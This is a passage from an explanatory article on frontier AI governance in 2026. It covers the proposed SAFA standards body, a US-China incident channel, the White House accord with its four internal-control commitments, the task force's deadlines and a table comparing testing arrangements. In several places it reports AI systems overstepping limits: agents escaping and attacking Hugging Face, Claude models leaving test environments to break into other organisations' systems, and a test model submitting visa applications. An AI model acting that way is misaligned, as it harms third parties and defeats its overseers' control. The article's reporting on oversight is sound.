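SAFA lacked much of what makes FINRA work. American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. A broker who dislikes a ruling can appeal but can't leave and carry on trading, whereas an AI company could leave SAFA whenever it liked. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that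 the founders had not set out any enforcement powers.

According to 李佳, the body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific practices. It would also decide who qualifies as an independent auditor.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests, but several members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If SAFA employed its own testers, it would be more like the film ratings board that Musk cited at the summit than his own proposal is.

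xAI is not one of the three founders, and 李佳's account of the plan does not mention it. The membership rules were still undecided, so Musk's company might be able to join later. The first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models, though SAFA might cover them once their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would decide which models had reached that point.

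This gives the founders a good deal of power over competitors. A low threshold would impose costly tests on small developers, while a high one would exempt models that might be dangerous. Some people in the industry already feared that the scheme would exclude makers of open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group, doubted that another organisation would solve much and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create such groups in response to public worry.

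The choice of leaders could ease or worsen some of these concerns. Those under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and David Friedberg, a co-host of the All-In Summit. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. 李佳 cautions that they had not contacted everyone on the list.

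Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject very well, but Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board, so he would be advising a body that sets the standards for his own company.

A new White House task force on AI could allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Official permission would make it harder for a large company to ignore the organisation, but only a law could give it powers like FINRA's.

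### What Trump and Xi agreed

Musk wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part in the testing. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, Ruberry reported that experts thought a sweeping agreement on AI was unlikely, and they were right. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, but they mention no agreement on testing.

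A channel of this kind could still prevent a disaster. If agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, China might not know whose they were, just as Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. China might then suspect the American military and retaliate. A quick call could explain that the agents had escaped. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

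But officials would use the channel only after something had gone wrong and the company responsible had noticed. OpenAI took more than a week to notice in July. The tests Musk proposed are supposed to find a dangerous tendency before a model is released, so the channel can't replace them.

Trump showed little interest in going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September. His reasoning makes sense for early access to models, since the country with better models gives away more in an exchange. It is weaker for safety, because an American lead wouldn't contain a badly behaved American model or stop a Chinese one from attacking American computers.

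Other governments went further on 22 September, when 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Stan reports that the next day, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint statement published on Government.nl in November, the signatories accepted that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" could manage all the risks alone. Musk, by contrast, had hoped that a few companies could start testing each other's models without waiting for diplomats.

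### The White House accord

On 14 September, the day of Musk's talk, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name he now prefers for AI). According to Duball, the document's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. All five American companies on Musk's list for mutual testing therefore took part. The text fills one page and the signatures another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

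1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
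4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking followed incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed one incident.

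Large companies already check their accounts in roughly this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. The United States made much of this compulsory for listed companies in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Unlike the accord, financial auditing also has common accounting rules, a public board that inspects auditors' work, and laws under which executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

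The agreement creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but earlier the same day Trump had promised never to stifle the technology.

Trump justified self-policing partly by saying that models are hard to inspect. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. Musk proposed to solve the same problem by having competitors inspect each other's models, whereas the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

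Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and another of the All-In hosts, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered.

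Critics doubted that promises would be enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them before.

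The promises were a bigger change for xAI than for most companies. Musk had dismissed safety departments as fake, but he has now signed an accord that requires an internal team to check safety controls. It would also bring back the outside review that xAI dropped from its risk framework in June.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and share good practice, which is close to the regular calls Musk suggested in July. The four commitments don't include the other part of his proposal, which was to give rivals a week or two to examine each new model.

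### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the group has no legal authority.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but did not discuss new rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

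The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility. They can't fine anyone, but companies that sell AI to the Pentagon have reasons to stay on good terms with a defence undersecretary. A warning from him probably has more influence than the accord's legal status suggests, though it may have less on a company without such contracts.

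On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Semafor reported the news first, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes its view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The White House published a statement that evening, from which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, compiled these deadlines:

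| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

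The last item is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company that tries and fails still meets the commitment. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have not defined the "critical areas" in which the controls must monitor alignment. There is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline.

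The dates are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. SAFA, which is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit, may not exist by then. Each company will therefore pick its own auditor, who will probably measure it against standards the company wrote.

Even so, the dates make the promises easier to check than the undated September text. On 1 January a journalist or senator can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. It would be more useful to ask whether the auditor may publish its findings. Under the accord the reports go to the board committee, and accounts of the text mention no duty to show them to anyone else.

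Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. xAI was not a member in July. It would need to join or take part some other way for the forum to represent all six signatories.

### How the arrangements compare

The four arrangements would catch different faults. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders did not know how much its agents were communicating, and rivals testing a finished model would almost certainly not have discovered this. An external auditor who checked whether warnings reached the right people might have found it, and embedded evaluators might have seen the agents' messages. Rivals are more likely to find faults in the model that its developer never thought to test for.

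OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators, and all six signatories have promised to hire auditors. A company could use both and still give competitors API access before a release. It is harder to decide what happens when a tester finds a serious problem and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. The accord's closest answer is its board committee, since directors can overrule a chief executive, which at SpaceX would mean overruling Musk.

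| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can see | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing | Rival companies | The model's answers, through an API | A week or two before release | The developer; rivals can only raise the alarm |
| Embedded evaluators | An outside team, such as METR's, working inside the company | Much of what employees see, including training and incidents | Continuously, from training onwards | The developer; evaluators can only report |
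| External auditors | A firm that the company hires | Evidence of whether safety controls work; the depth of access is not fixed | After hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | The developer, whose board committee should see that it fixes faults |
| Standards body (SAFA) | Outside testers, and perhaps its own staff | Not yet decided | Before release, once the body exists | Not yet decided |
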